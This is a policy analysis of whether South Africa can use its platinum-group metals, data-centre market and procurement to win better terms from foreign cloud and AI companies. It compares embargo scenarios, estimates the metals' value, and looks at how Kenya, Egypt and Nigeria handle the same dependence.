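Other PGMs are used in factory equipment rather than in the finished product. Glass companies draw molten glass through platinum-rhodium nozzles to make the fibre that reinforces circuit boards. Crystal growers use platinum or iridium crucibles because these withstand extreme heat without contaminating the crystal. According to WPIC's *AI and platinum group metal applications*, at least four types of crystal grown this way go into the optical links that carry data between AI computers.

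If South Africa stopped exporting platinum, a glass factory could keep using its platinum nozzles and recast them when they wore out. It would have trouble expanding long before it had to stop production. WPIC's forecasts show how much this demand depends on new factories. In its November release, WPIC (2026) expected platinum demand from glass makers to rise 30% in 2026 and then fall 11% in 2027. It expected electrical demand to rise 35% and then fall 35%, because manufacturers had no plans to add more capacity.

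In WPIC's second-quarter forecast for 2026, all electrical uses, many of them unrelated to AI, account for 118,000 of the 7.1 million ounces of platinum demand, or less than 2%. Jewellers use sixteen times as much, and carmakers, who need platinum for catalytic converters, use about twenty-five times as much. The higher growth forecast in November would bring the electrical share to roughly 2%.

Electronics is the largest market for ruthenium, according to SFA (Oxford)'s *The Ruthenium Market*. In May, the refiner and chemicals company Johnson Matthey (2026) expected hard-disk makers to use more ruthenium in 2026 than in any of the previous five years. But it forecast that total ruthenium demand would fall 6% because chemical companies were buying less.

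WPIC does not yet have a figure for AI's total use of platinum. Its research director, Ed Sterck, said crucibles for optical crystals could add 300,000 ounces of demand over roughly four years if the world keeps building 13 gigawatts of data centres annually (Peyper, 2026, *AI boom could add 300,000 oz to platinum demand by 2030*). He thought other uses might each need between 50,000 and 100,000 ounces a year. These are early estimates from an organisation that exists to promote platinum, so they are more likely to be too high than too low.

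### How much South African metal goes into data centres

A rough calculation suggests that data centres and their suppliers take about 550,000 ounces of South African platinum-group metals a year, worth some $900 million. Its assumptions are deliberately generous, counting all platinum in electronics and a quarter of the platinum that glass makers buy as data-centre demand. It also assumes that electronics takes a third of the world's ruthenium, that data centres use 50,000 ounces of palladium a year, and that South Africa supplies each metal in proportion to its share of mining.

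| Use | World demand per year (ounces) | From South Africa (ounces) | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platinum in electronics | 118,000 | 84,000 | $130 million |
| Platinum crucibles for optical crystals | 75,000 | 53,000 | $82 million |
| Platinum nozzles for circuit-board glass | 132,000 | 94,000 | $146 million |
| Ruthenium in electronics | 330,000 | 300,000 | $525 million |
| Palladium in data centres | 50,000 | 19,000 | $20 million |
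| Total | 705,000 | 550,000 | about $900 million |

The table uses a platinum price of about $1,550 an ounce, the mid-2026 level according to WPIC's figures, and a palladium price of $1,100, the 2025 average. The ruthenium price is $1,750, the March 2026 price from *Ruthenium prices hit record high as AI boom squeezes supply*. The table omits rhodium and iridium because there is too little data on how much of them AI suppliers use.

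On these assumptions, AI uses 6% of South Africa's platinum, a third of its ruthenium and less than 1% of its palladium. Together these make up about 9% of what the country earns from the three metals. The ruthenium figure is the least certain and the most important. If electronics used half of the world's ruthenium instead of a third, the total would rise to nearly $1.2 billion.

A low-value input can still give its supplier leverage. A data centre can cost billions of dollars, and its owner would pay far more than the market price for the last few kilograms of metal needed to finish it. This would help South Africa if buyers had no other source, but they could buy platinum that would otherwise go to customers less willing to pay.

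### What would happen if South Africa withheld the metal

If the government stopped all platinum exports, recycling and foreign mines would still supply about 3.4 million ounces a year, ten times what AI uses in the table above. Even if this also cut off Zimbabwe's platinum, which passes through South African refineries, the remaining supply would be nearly nine times what AI needs. Carmakers and jewellers would suffer badly, but hard-disk makers would probably just pay more. If the price tripled, the world's electronics companies together would spend about $370 million more a year on platinum, a small sum for their industry.

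The government couldn't direct the embargo at AI companies either. IPA points out that buyers can't distinguish newly mined metal from recycled metal after refining. A trader in Zurich could buy South African platinum for a jeweller and sell it to a disk maker instead.

Stocks would also give buyers time. WPIC expects about 2.1 million ounces of platinum to be held outside mining and manufacturing companies at the end of 2026. That would meet total demand for three and a half months, or AI's demand alone for more than six years. American buyers may already be stocking up. Schulte estimates that US platinum imports rose from 70,500 kilograms in 2024 to 99,000 in 2025.

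The embargo would cost South Africa much more than it would cost AI companies. Platinum, palladium and ruthenium together bring in about $10 billion a year at the prices above, and the PGM industry employs roughly 180,000 people in the country. The state can legally restrict exports, as it did with scrap metal in 2022, but publicly listed companies own the mines, and their shareholders and workers would bear most of the cost of an embargo meant to improve the terms of cloud contracts.

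Ruthenium is a better candidate for an embargo. Because it is a by-product of platinum mining, South Africa could stockpile it and go on selling platinum, so the mines would stay open and few people would lose their jobs. The country would give up about $1.6 billion a year. Producers elsewhere supply perhaps 100,000 ounces, less than a third of what electronics needs on the estimate above. Recycling wouldn't fill the gap quickly, because most recycled ruthenium goes back to the company that already owned it. Even without an embargo, the consultancy Metals Focus predicted a shortfall of 203,000 ounces in 2026.

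A ban on ruthenium exports could therefore cause real trouble for hard-disk and resistor makers within a year. But they have already coped with very high prices. Ruthenium rose from $560 to $1,750 an ounce between March 2025 and March 2026, and Johnson Matthey still expected disk makers to buy more of it. Part of the reason, according to Mining Weekly's *Ultra-rare metal rides AI boom as commodities star performer*, is that a hard disk contains only a minuscule amount.

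Disk makers are also moving to heat-assisted magnetic recording, which uses a laser to heat the spot where the drive writes data. This technology needs much less ruthenium, according to IPA, while WPIC says higher-capacity drives need more platinum. Manufacturers are thus moving from the metal over which South Africa has most control to one that is easier to get elsewhere, and an embargo would give them a reason to move faster.

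Something similar happened with palladium around 2000. Russia repeatedly delayed exports, and the price rose from under $200 an ounce in early 1997 to more than $1,000 in early 2001. Capacitor makers, which had been among the largest users, switched most of their production to nickel. Ford bought large stocks near the peak and lost about $1 billion when the price collapsed. The delays showed that a shortage of a platinum-group metal could hurt buyers, but the electronics industry never went back to using as much palladium.

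Mining companies' need for new customers gives them another reason to oppose an embargo. About 60% of the world's PGMs go into catalytic converters, which battery-powered cars don't have. In February 2026 Johnson Matthey and the South African miners Sibanye-Stillwater and Valterra Platinum started a joint programme to find new uses for the metals, including in electronics. Manufacturers would be less likely to design products around a metal if its main supplier had just withheld it for political leverage.

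Even a severe ruthenium shortage would mostly hurt companies other than those South Africa wants to influence. Suppose the Johannesburg hospital wants its American cloud company to promise six months' notice before closing an account. The ruthenium buyers would be firms such as Heraeus in Germany or Tanaka in Japan, which make coating materials for the disk manufacturers that supply the cloud company. None of these firms can change the hospital's contract. The cloud company would notice the shortage only when drives became scarce, and it would probably look for other storage before negotiating with the South African government.

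It might also ask Washington for help. The US government could impose new tariffs on South African cars and fruit or put sanctions on the responsible officials. It could also restrict chip sales, which would cause the interruption that technological sovereignty is supposed to prevent. South African mining companies would be exposed too, since Sibanye-Stillwater owns the PGM mines in Montana.

Trade law is a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally prohibit export bans, with exceptions for conservation and national security. But the WTO's appeal body has had no judges for years, so a country that loses a case can stall by appealing. South Africa's trade agreement with the European Union also limits new export taxes.

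### When mineral controls have worked

Other countries have used minerals to put pressure on buyers, with very different results:

| Exporter and mineral | Control | Aim | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, rare earths | Export licences from April 2025 | Relief from US tariffs and technology controls | The US relaxed some controls and later cut a tariff |
| China, gallium | Licences from 2023, ban on sales to the US from December 2024 | Retaliation for US chip controls | Prices outside China rose sharply, but the chip controls remained |
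| Congo, cobalt | Export ban in February 2025, quotas from October 2025 | A higher price | The price more than doubled in 2025 |
| Indonesia, nickel ore | Full ban from January 2020 | Smelters at home | Nickel exports rose roughly tenfold in value between 2017 and 2022, with Chinese companies owning most of the smelters |

China's rare earths are the best precedent for Adams's argument, because Beijing traded minerals for technology. American carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks after China restricted exports, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for several days. After the two governments agreed to restart shipments, Washington lifted its restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also linked the resumption of Nvidia's H20 chip sales in China to the magnet agreement.

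South Africa lacks most of what gave China this leverage. China mines rare earths, refines about 90% of them and makes about 90% of the strongest magnets, so a carmaker couldn't avoid relying on China by finding ore elsewhere. South Africa refines its platinum-group metals but makes few of the coatings and components that go into a disk drive. The affected company was also American, and its government could grant what China wanted. Unlike China's, South Africa's economy isn't large enough to survive a trade war with the United States.

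Even China's power over rare earths weakened after China first used it. In 2010 it held back shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan then financed the Australian producer Lynas and reduced the Chinese share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. In 2014 China also lost a WTO case over its export quotas, which it then dropped.

Gallium resembles ruthenium more closely. China produces nearly all of the world's new gallium, a greater share than South Africa has of any PGM. But the United States needs only some tens of tonnes a year, so buyers could draw on stocks or buy through other countries. China's export ban didn't persuade Washington to lift its chip controls, and Beijing suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 as part of a broader truce. The world's mines produce only about 30 tonnes of ruthenium a year, so it is also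 easy to stockpile and hard to track once exported.

Congo succeeded by seeking something simpler, a higher price, which any buyer can pay. It mines around three-quarters of the world's cobalt, and for 2026 and 2027 it limited exports to 96,600 tonnes a year, less than half of what it produced in 2024. The limits may hurt Congo later, since battery makers are already moving to designs without cobalt and Indonesia is producing more of it.

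Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports worked because smelting companies wanted to be near the ore, and the government was asking them for smelters. South Africa already has the benefits of local processing, because its platinum-group metals pass through local refineries. The next step would be to require or subsidise factories that make disk coatings or catalysts. These factories would create jobs and skills but would not directly affect who controls the country's data.

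Three conditions seem to have mattered most in these cases: buyers couldn't find a replacement quickly, whoever felt the shortage could grant what the exporter wanted, and the exporter could bear the cost for longer than the buyer. South Africa meets the first condition for ruthenium, though probably only until disk makers adapt. It doesn't meet the second, because the firms that would run short don't write cloud contracts. On the third, it could outlast buyers if the dispute were limited to a ruthenium ban, but not if Washington retaliated against its other exports.

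Congo's experience suggests a more modest approach, in which the state could use revenue from the metals to buy computing power, such as its own processors, without having to threaten anybody. A 1% levy on South Africa's three main AI-related PGMs would raise about $100 million a year, roughly what Microsoft's new investment in the country amounts to annually. Mining companies already pay royalties, so the Treasury would need to either raise these or set aside part of what it collects.

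### Platinum as part of a wider minerals deal

Adams could reply that an embargo is the wrong test, because countries rarely bargain over one metal alone. South Africa also has more than 30% of the world's manganese reserves, according to Intelpoint's *South Africa holds nearly 83% of global platinum group metal reserves*, and is the largest producer of chrome ore. The United States imports all the manganese ore and 89% of the platinum it uses, and about half of the imported platinum came from South Africa between 2021 and 2024. In a deal covering several minerals, South Africa would promise secure supplies and ask for AI chips, research computing or legal protection for its public data in return.

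This version of the argument is much stronger because South Africa would be negotiating with the US government, which controls some of the things South Africa needs, such as chip export licences and exemptions from sanctions. The withdrawn draft had only one line on critical minerals and did not propose such a trade.

The US government also wants the metals. It exempted PGMs from its 2025 tariff on South African goods. After an inquiry into mineral imports under Section 232, which allows trade restrictions for national security, it said it would negotiate supply agreements with other countries. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership with several allies that covers the AI supply chain from minerals to computing power. This partnership is close to the exchange Adams has in mind, but South Africa was not a founding member.

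South Africa's own attempt at such a bargain has achieved little. In its 2025 trade offer to Washington, it proposed cooperating on critical minerals and buying American gas, but the tariff took effect anyway. Neither government appears to have announced a minerals agreement since. One reason may be that American companies can already buy all the South African platinum they want. South Africa would have to offer something extra, such as long-term contracts, a share in new refineries or metal for an American stockpile.

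Congo's agreement with the United States in December 2025 shows that a wider deal over minerals can win a powerful country's attention without securing what the smaller country wants most. Congo gave American investors preferential access to its minerals and hoped for help in ending its war with the M23 rebels, whom Rwanda backs. It got high-level American attention that it was unlikely to get otherwise, but M23 captured the city of Uvira within a week of the signing ceremony.

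The European Union may be a more promising partner. It mines essentially no ruthenium, South Africa is one of its main sources of iridium and ruthenium, and European hydrogen projects are starting to use iridium on a commercial scale. The two sides agreed on a critical minerals partnership in November 2025, and Intelpoint reports that the EU is promoting €12 billion of investment in South Africa. The EU can't supply Nvidia's chips or change the American CLOUD Act, but it partly owns supercomputers, such as LUMI, that South African researchers need. The government could ask for guaranteed time on them as part of the same relationship.

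## Does South Africa's data-centre market give it bargaining power?

The data-centre market gives South Africa some bargaining power, but less than Adams claims, and mostly over how cloud companies treat their South African customers. Microsoft and Amazon want those customers and must follow the country's rules to serve them. They need South Africa much less as a place to run AI, because they can do most of that elsewhere.

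### What the $2.16 billion measures

Adams wrote that the market was worth $2.16 billion in 2024, "according to one analysis". The figure matches the one in *South Africa Data Center Market Investment Analysis & Growth Opportunities 2025-2030*, a ResearchAndMarkets press release for a report by the consultancy Arizton. Arizton measured investment in servers, electrical and cooling equipment, and construction, according to the catalogue entry for that edition of the report, *South Africa Data Center Market*. Much of this money presumably leaves the country to pay for imported equipment.

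Data-centre operators earn far less from their customers than builders and equipment buyers spend. Arizton's *South Africa Data Center Colocation Market* puts colocation revenue, the income from renting out space and power for other companies' servers, at $470 million in 2025. The government also expects less investment than Arizton does. In February, President Ramaphosa spoke of more than R50 billion over three years, or about $1 billion a year. Arizton's investment total is higher, possibly because it includes customers' spending on their own servers.

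South Africa's data-centre market is Africa's largest on every available measure. The newer edition of Arizton's *South Africa Data Center Market* puts it at $2.55 billion for 2025. Arizton's total for the continent was $3.64 billion, according to w.media's *African data center investment market expected to top US$ 8.76 billion* (2026), so South Africa had 70% of it. Arizton's forecasts imply that this share will be about 60% in 2031.

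Capacity, measured in megawatts of power available to servers, is a better guide to what the country has. Xalam Analytics' *South Africa Data Center Market Briefing* (2025) estimated that South Africa had 350 MW in use or ready to rent in 2024, while Nigeria, Kenya, Ethiopia and Tanzania each had less than 60 MW. DC Byte's *South Africa* and Daily Maverick's *Competing with massive data* (2026) give higher figures that include unbuilt sites.

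| Measure | Figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment in 2024 | $2.16 billion | ResearchAndMarkets |
| Investment in 2025 | $2.55 billion | Arizton |
| Forecast investment in 2031 | $5.28 billion | Arizton |
| Colocation revenue in 2025 | $470 million | Arizton |
| Capacity in use or ready to rent, 2024 | 350 MW | Xalam Analytics |
| Capacity including planned sites | 665 MW | DC Byte |
| Capacity if announced expansions go ahead | Over 1,200 MW | Daily Maverick |

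Bryce Allan, head of sustainability at Teraco, told Reuters that some developers advertise "bragawatts", or exaggerated capacity figures, and that a new site takes years to reach even half its stated capacity (*South Africa's data centre 'gold rush' risks resource crunch*, 2026).

### How much South Africa matters to the hyperscalers

The investment bank Goldman Sachs projected that hyperscalers would spend $1.15 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2027, TechCentral reported in February. That projection was probably too low, because at the start of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year. The data-centre investment that Arizton counted in South Africa in 2025, by all companies, equals 0.4% of that amount.

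Microsoft's R5.4 billion commitment, about $300 million over almost three years, is less than the company's average daily capital spending in the last quarter of 2025, which was about $400 million.

A company that invests so little in a country can easily leave, but it can also easily afford to meet a modest demand. If South Africa asked for an audit or a training programme costing $5 million a year, Microsoft would barely notice the expense. It would worry more about other countries asking for the same thing. Adams wants South Africa to set a precedent for the rest of Africa. That aim is attractive, but it gives the companies a reason to refuse even cheap terms.

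### Before and after a company builds

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts from a foreign company to its host country once the company has built something it can't move. He was thinking of mines and oil wells, and called this shift the "obsolescing bargain".

Suppose a cloud company plans to spend R10 billion in Johannesburg, with R4 billion for the building and its power connection and R6 billion for servers. A site in another country would earn it R300 million less, so before construction the government can ask for terms that cost the company up to R300 million. After construction, the company could ship its servers abroad, but it would have to spend another R4 billion on a building and power connection. If the old building sold for only R1 billion, moving would cost R3.3 billion, including the lower earnings. The government could then impose terms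 costing eleven times as much before the company would prefer to leave.

Companies know this and protect themselves by asking for guarantees or building in stages. Cloud companies also have a protection that mining companies lack, because most of the value of an AI data centre is in its servers, which need replacing every five or six years. A company that dislikes a new rule can stop replacing them.

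Customers' dependence also strengthens Microsoft's bargaining position. Once the Johannesburg hospital has built its software around Microsoft's cloud, a minister who threatens Microsoft also threatens the hospital's service. This is the best argument for Adams's view that very little will be renegotiable later, and it applies especially to contracts government bodies have already signed.

A legislature can regulate data centres that already exist. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers the right to switch cloud providers and bans switching charges from January 2027, including at data centres built long before. In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already stopped charging departing customers worldwide to transfer their data out. South African customers therefore got this benefit without their government asking for it. But these companies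 can't give up the EU market, and South Africa might not have won the same change alone.

### Has delay forfeited the chance?

Adams warned in April that every day without a policy meant more investment on the companies' own terms. Some of that has happened. *Cape Town Approves Two Hyperscale Data Centres Totalling ~174MW* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the city approved the two centres in July. Their combined load of about 174 MW is half the data-centre capacity available in the whole country in 2024. Reuters reported that a centre by the American operator Equinix was approved that month, and it is probably one of the two.

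In August Equinix was also expanding its first Johannesburg data centre to 24 MW. But it had left a R7.5 billion expansion site undeveloped, according to the full headline of *Equinix Scales Johannesburg Data Centre to 24MW* (Whitehead, 2026). The government can still set terms for whatever Equinix builds there.

If the total really rises from 350 MW to more than 1,200 MW, over two-thirds of the announced capacity was also still to come when Adams wrote. By delaying, the government has lost a chance to negotiate over particular projects, and it had already missed its chance with Microsoft's R5.4 billion in March 2025, a year before the draft came out. It can still set terms for the next round of construction.

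A national policy wouldn't necessarily have changed the Cape Town approvals. The city granted them, and the withdrawn draft would have given it no new conditions to impose.

### The R500 million threshold

Adams took his proposals from "a detailed policy analysis" submitted to the department. He didn't name its author, but it was probably his own South African Technology and Economic Competitiveness Initiative. He leads the initiative's engagement with the draft, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor biography, *Nathan-Ross Adams*. The analysis is therefore probably not independent support for his proposals, though this doesn't weaken the proposals themselves.

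The mandatory minimum terms would apply to foreign computing investments above R500 million (about $30 million), a threshold low enough to cover nearly every large foreign project. Arizton's *Africa's Data Center Market Heads Toward USD 8.76 Billion by 2031* (2026) estimates that building a data centre in Egypt costs $8 to $10 per watt. At $10 per watt, R500 million would build about 3 MW of capacity, excluding servers.

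Adams mentions data sovereignty guarantees and technology transfer but doesn't give a full list of terms. Maetsa wants jurisdiction, audit and exit rights in public contracts, and for infrastructure investments he would add resilience and skills transfer. For the hospital, this could mean that South African courts would hear its disputes with the cloud company, an inspector could examine the company's systems, and the service would keep running if the link to the parent company failed. The company would also train local engineers and help the hospital move its records elsewhere.

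The word "foreign" could make the rule apply to the wrong companies. Cavaleros, a Johannesburg group, has announced two campuses with a combined 560 MW. If it rented them to an American cloud company, the rule would not apply because the investment was local, even though the American company would control the servers. Cassava's AI factory might fall under the rule because the group's head office is in London, although it is one of the few African alternatives to the hyperscalers. Applying the terms to whoever operates the servers, regardless of nationality, would make more sense.

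South Africa also has no general system for screening foreign investment. A policy is not legally binding, so Parliament would probably have to pass an Act before an official could impose the terms on a new data centre.

### Reporting computing capacity

Adams doesn't say how large an operator would have to be before it had to report its computing capacity. The threshold the United States used would be too high for South Africa. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors at about 10¹⁵ each. The first phase of Cassava's South African facility has about 3,000 Nvidia processors, according to Arizton, which would give it roughly 3% of that capacity if they are similar to H100s.

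The European Union has a more suitable rule, which requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report energy and water use every year. A South African version could also cover the number and type of AI processors. Operators already know these figures, so reporting them would cost little.

The public currently learns very little about data centres. When Daily Maverick asked Eskom and several municipalities how much electricity they use, the bodies refused to say, arguing either that POPIA prohibited disclosure or that they had no statistics. The POPIA argument has some basis, because the Act can protect information about companies as well as people. A legal duty to report would settle the matter. In August the British non-profit Foxglove (2026) told the South African Human Rights Commission that there was a "near-total lack of transparency" from developers and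 public authorities.

Adams's other proposals concern the state more than the companies. The AI Safety Institute would monitor the build-up of AI capabilities, and the government would designate "champion" sectors that create data for South African models.

### The four roles for cloud companies

The proposal to make cloud companies help enforce AI rules comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford and several partners. They compare cloud companies to airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. These are the four roles they propose, applied to South Africa:

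| Role | What the cloud company would do | Difficulty in South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securer | Protect models and training data from theft | Few, since companies already have reasons to do this |
| Record keeper | Record which customers use how much computing | Records may be abroad, and officials would need a right to see them |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and whether large AI projects follow the rules | The country has no binding AI safety rules to check against |
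| Enforcer | Restrict or cut off customers who break the rules | Gives a foreign supplier another reason to suspend a South African customer |

Keeping records is technically the easiest, because cloud companies already track usage for billing. They can probably also tell whether a customer is training a large model or just running one. But Heim and colleagues found that companies can't yet verify details such as what data a customer used without seeing the customer's code and data. Requiring such thorough checks would give foreign companies more access to the data South Africa wants to protect.

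Heim and colleagues designed the roles for the most advanced AI systems, whose developers spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a single computing job. South Africa's data centres have few such customers, if any, and Allan says they don't focus on training AI. Heim and colleagues also warn that companies could move their AI work to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopted the scheme together.

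Adams considers the roles "well within the bargaining power" of South Africa's market. That seems right for record-keeping and security, which cost little. But the roles mainly concern safety and would do little for sovereignty. The hospital needs limits on when its supplier can cut off service, while an enforcement duty would require the supplier to cut it off in more cases.

### Buying as a government

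Public procurement is probably the state's best tool, because a cloud company that wants a government contract has to accept the government's terms. The state can ask for customer-held encryption keys or help with moving off the service without passing a new law. South Africa isn't a party to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, so it is freer than most rich countries to favour local suppliers, although the constitution requires public buying to be fair, competitive and cost-effective.

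If the nine provinces each spent R50 million a year on cloud services, they could negotiate one contract worth R450 million a year instead of nine separate ones. They could also threaten to choose another provider, which is credible while American companies and Huawei are competing for customers. Xalam Analytics found that only about 75% of commercial data-centre capacity was in use in 2024 and described strong pressure on prices, so owners have reason to accept a large customer's conditions.

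Procurement covers only what the state buys, so it does nothing for a private clinic or a bank. Departments also have to want the terms enough to pay for them, and one with a tight budget will be tempted by the cheapest offer.

### Black economic empowerment

Under the Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment (BEE) laws, companies earn points for black ownership, training and buying from black-owned suppliers. A poor score makes it harder to sell to the state and to large companies. Multinationals that don't sell shares in their local subsidiaries can earn the ownership points through an "equity equivalent" programme. They normally contribute either 25% of the value of their South African operations or 4% of their local revenue each year.

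Microsoft and Amazon have both used such programmes. Microsoft's latest is worth about R1.3 billion over ten years and supports skills and small businesses. The government has to approve each programme, so it could ask companies to provide computing time for universities or train engineers to run open-weight models. A cloud company with R5 billion in local revenue would owe R200 million a year under the 4% rule, enough to buy several hundred advanced AI processors. The companies have already accepted the principle of these programmes, so such requests might be easier to negotiate than a new set of minimum terms.

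South African regulations require holders of the main telecom licences to be 30% owned by people from historically disadvantaged groups. Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which runs the satellite internet service Starlink, refused to sell a stake and has publicly complained about the rule. Instead, it offered to spend R500 million on connecting 5,000 rural schools.

In December 2025 Malatsi issued a policy direction that supported letting equity equivalent programmes count in telecoms, as they already did in other industries. The direction didn't give Starlink a licence, because the independent regulator sets its own rules. Critics accused the minister of bending the law for one billionaire. The following month, the MP Songezo Zibi explained in TechCentral why Starlink was a "hard no" for him.

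South Africa could keep Starlink out because the company needs a licence to serve customers there. But keeping it out didn't secure a 30% stake, and rural households went without the service while several neighbouring countries approved it. Cloud companies don't need that kind of licence, so the government couldn't keep them out the same way even if it were willing to accept similar consequences.

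### How the Competition Commission won money from Google

The Competition Commission had more success with Google. In 2023 it began an inquiry into whether digital platforms were harming South African news publishers. Its provisional report in February 2025 proposed that Google pay the media R300 million to R500 million a year for three to five years, and suggested a possible levy if it didn't. In November 2025 the two sides settled on a package worth R688 million over five years.

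That is about R138 million a year, less than half the lowest amount the commission had first proposed. Still, a South African regulator got a large American company to pay for something it would not otherwise have funded on that scale. Google couldn't move its South African users to another country, and its data centres did not affect the outcome. If the commission opened a similar inquiry into cloud services, it could examine exit fees and software licensing, which affect far more customers than a rule on new buildings would.

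The commission can also attach public-interest conditions when it reviews a merger. Open Access Data Centres needed its approval to buy seven data centres from NTT Data, for example. But the investments that concern Adams most are hyperscalers building their own data centres, and these involve no merger for the commission to review.

### Energy and environmental permits

Data centres need many permits, and officials can refuse any of them. In an opinion piece for TechCentral, one investor listed grid connections, municipal supply agreements, environmental approvals and water-use licences.

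However, an official can't use a permit for an unrelated purpose. A court would probably strike down a water licence that required Microsoft to give customers their encryption keys. Permits are better suited to conditions about electricity and water, including public reporting on both.

Enforcement is also weak. Operators need environmental approval to store large amounts of diesel for backup generators, but many discover this only after exceeding the limit, according to the University of Cape Town's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa’s AI factories*. They can then apply for approval and pay a fine of up to R5 million. The maximum fine is 1% of the cost of a R500 million project, and some developers might gladly pay it to open sooner.

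### Electricity, rival hosts and nervous investors

The evidence is mixed on whether South Africa still struggles to supply power, which opponents of strict terms give as a reason not to be demanding. *Geordin Hill-Lewis holds the key to South Africa’s data centre future* (Schutters, 2026) describes a "relative abundance" of electricity after years of power cuts, and Eskom told Reuters that data centres put no pressure on the grid. Yet TechCentral called electricity arguably the biggest constraint on data-centre growth. These accounts can both be true if the country has enough power stations but developers still have to wait for a connection at a particular site. The announced expansions would put pressure on the grid, since 1,200 MW is more than Eskom cuts in one stage of its rotating blackouts.

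Scarce electricity can also strengthen the government's position, because the state can ration it. Civil rights groups have already demanded a halt to construction over water and power (Magome and Gumede, 2026, *Civil rights groups call to halt South Africa's data center boom*). A minister facing that pressure can more credibly tell companies that only the best offers will get a connection.

Competition from other host countries weakens South Africa's bargaining power more for AI than for other computing. A bank's payment system needs its servers nearby. A round trip by fibre between Johannesburg and Cairo, about 6,300 kilometres apart, would take at least 63 milliseconds. That delay adds up if a payment requires dozens of exchanges between computers, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice it. A company that disliked South Africa's terms could keep its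 ordinary cloud in Johannesburg and put its AI processors in Egypt or Europe.

However, data centres are getting harder to build in some places. New York announced a moratorium on new ones in July. According to the DC Byte analysis in *Land availability gives SA edge in data centre race* (Malinga, 2026), the established European hubs are short of land and power, and South Africa is among the emerging alternatives. But South Africa would have only 0.7% of the 93 gigawatts that DC Byte counts across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, including planned sites, so developers have plenty of other places to consider.

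It is unclear how much new terms would deter investors. Xalam Analytics treats South Africa's data protection and localisation rules as a strength, and Wesgro's *Overview of the Global and African Data Centre Landscape* (2026) presents local storage of some public data as an advantage. Wesgro, the Western Cape's investment promotion agency, is unlikely to promote a rule it expects to deter investors. However, local storage rules create business for local data centres, while an audit right or a technology transfer condition only adds costs.

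US retaliation may be a greater risk than lost investment. In February 2026 the United States ordered its diplomats to fight foreign data sovereignty rules, TechCentral reported. A South African rule aimed only at foreign companies would be an obvious target.

### What Singapore got from the hyperscalers

Singapore has imposed conditions on hyperscalers and still attracted them. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when existing ones were using about 7% of its electricity. In 2022 it reopened applications as a competition, in which companies had to meet strict energy-efficiency standards and show how they would benefit the economy. The government received more than 20 proposals and the following year chose four, from Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and TikTok's owner ByteDance. It gave them about 80 MW of capacity in total.

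The companies accepted the conditions because Singapore has rich customers, excellent cable connections and very little spare capacity. But much of the business it turned away went to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, which became one of Asia's fastest-growing data-centre markets. Singapore could accept that loss because it had too many data centres for its power supply. The conditions also concerned energy and economic benefits, which companies find easier to accept than limits on their control over a cloud service.

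South Africa could copy Singapore's competition among developers where grid connections are scarce, for example by giving priority to those that reserve some computing for universities. But copying Singapore's long refusal to approve new data centres would mean giving up investment that South Africa badly wants.

### The 2026 budget

The Treasury is trying to attract more data centres. In his budget speech on 25 February, Finance Minister Enoch Godongwana said data infrastructure "should be considered as critical as electricity, ports and transport networks". He promised the Treasury would explore ways to help the industry expand and make South Africa a regional hub, but gave no details. The speech didn't change data centres' legal status.

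TechCentral suggested that incentives could include special economic zones, where companies pay 15% tax on profits instead of 27%, as well as faster tax deductions for buildings, relief from value-added tax on imported equipment, and priority grid connections. These would make South Africa more competitive with other host countries, but would weaken its negotiating position if the government granted them before asking for anything in return.

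Tax relief could instead pay for the terms that Adams and Maetsa want. A data-centre company with R1 billion in taxable profit would save R120 million a year in a special economic zone. If audits, training and exit rights cost it R40 million, it would still be R80 million better off, so it would have good reason to accept. Companies that disliked the terms could build without the tax break, so the government would risk losing much less investment than with a mandatory rule. The Treasury would lose revenue, and it would need to check that companies weren't collecting tax breaks for data centres they would have built anyway.

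## How do Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya deal with the same dependence?

Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya all want more computing power within their borders, and all three expect foreign companies to supply much of it. Kenya has described its dependence more fully than South Africa did, Egypt has the most practical plan for buying hardware, and Nigeria is doing the most to pool its government's purchases. None appears to have required hyperscalers to guarantee data sovereignty or transfer technology as a condition of investing, which is what Adams wants South Africa to do.

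### Which documents are in force

Kenya's main document, the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), is final but not binding. It dates from March 2025, and the government has since added an implementation roadmap. In July 2026 the government opened a public consultation on a draft AI and Other Emerging Technologies Policy, according to allAfrica's *Govt Opens Public Participation On Kenya's AI Policy* (2026). No final version of that policy appears to have followed.

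Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill would have bound companies in Kenya. It had its first reading in April 2026 and would have created an Office of the AI Commissioner (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, 2026). A Senate committee rejected it over its penalties and compliance rules, Ngugi reported in October (*Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026). By 4 December the committee had recommended that the Senate drop the bill and wait for a national policy (Whitehead, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026). South African MPs, by contrast, are considering an AI Act while their policy is still unfinished.

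Egypt's strategy is final too. The National Council for AI issued it on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence unveiled second edition of National AI Strategy*. The strategy itself, the Government of Egypt's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, states that an AI law was in its "final development phase" and lists the laws that applied in the meantime, including the data protection law of 2020.

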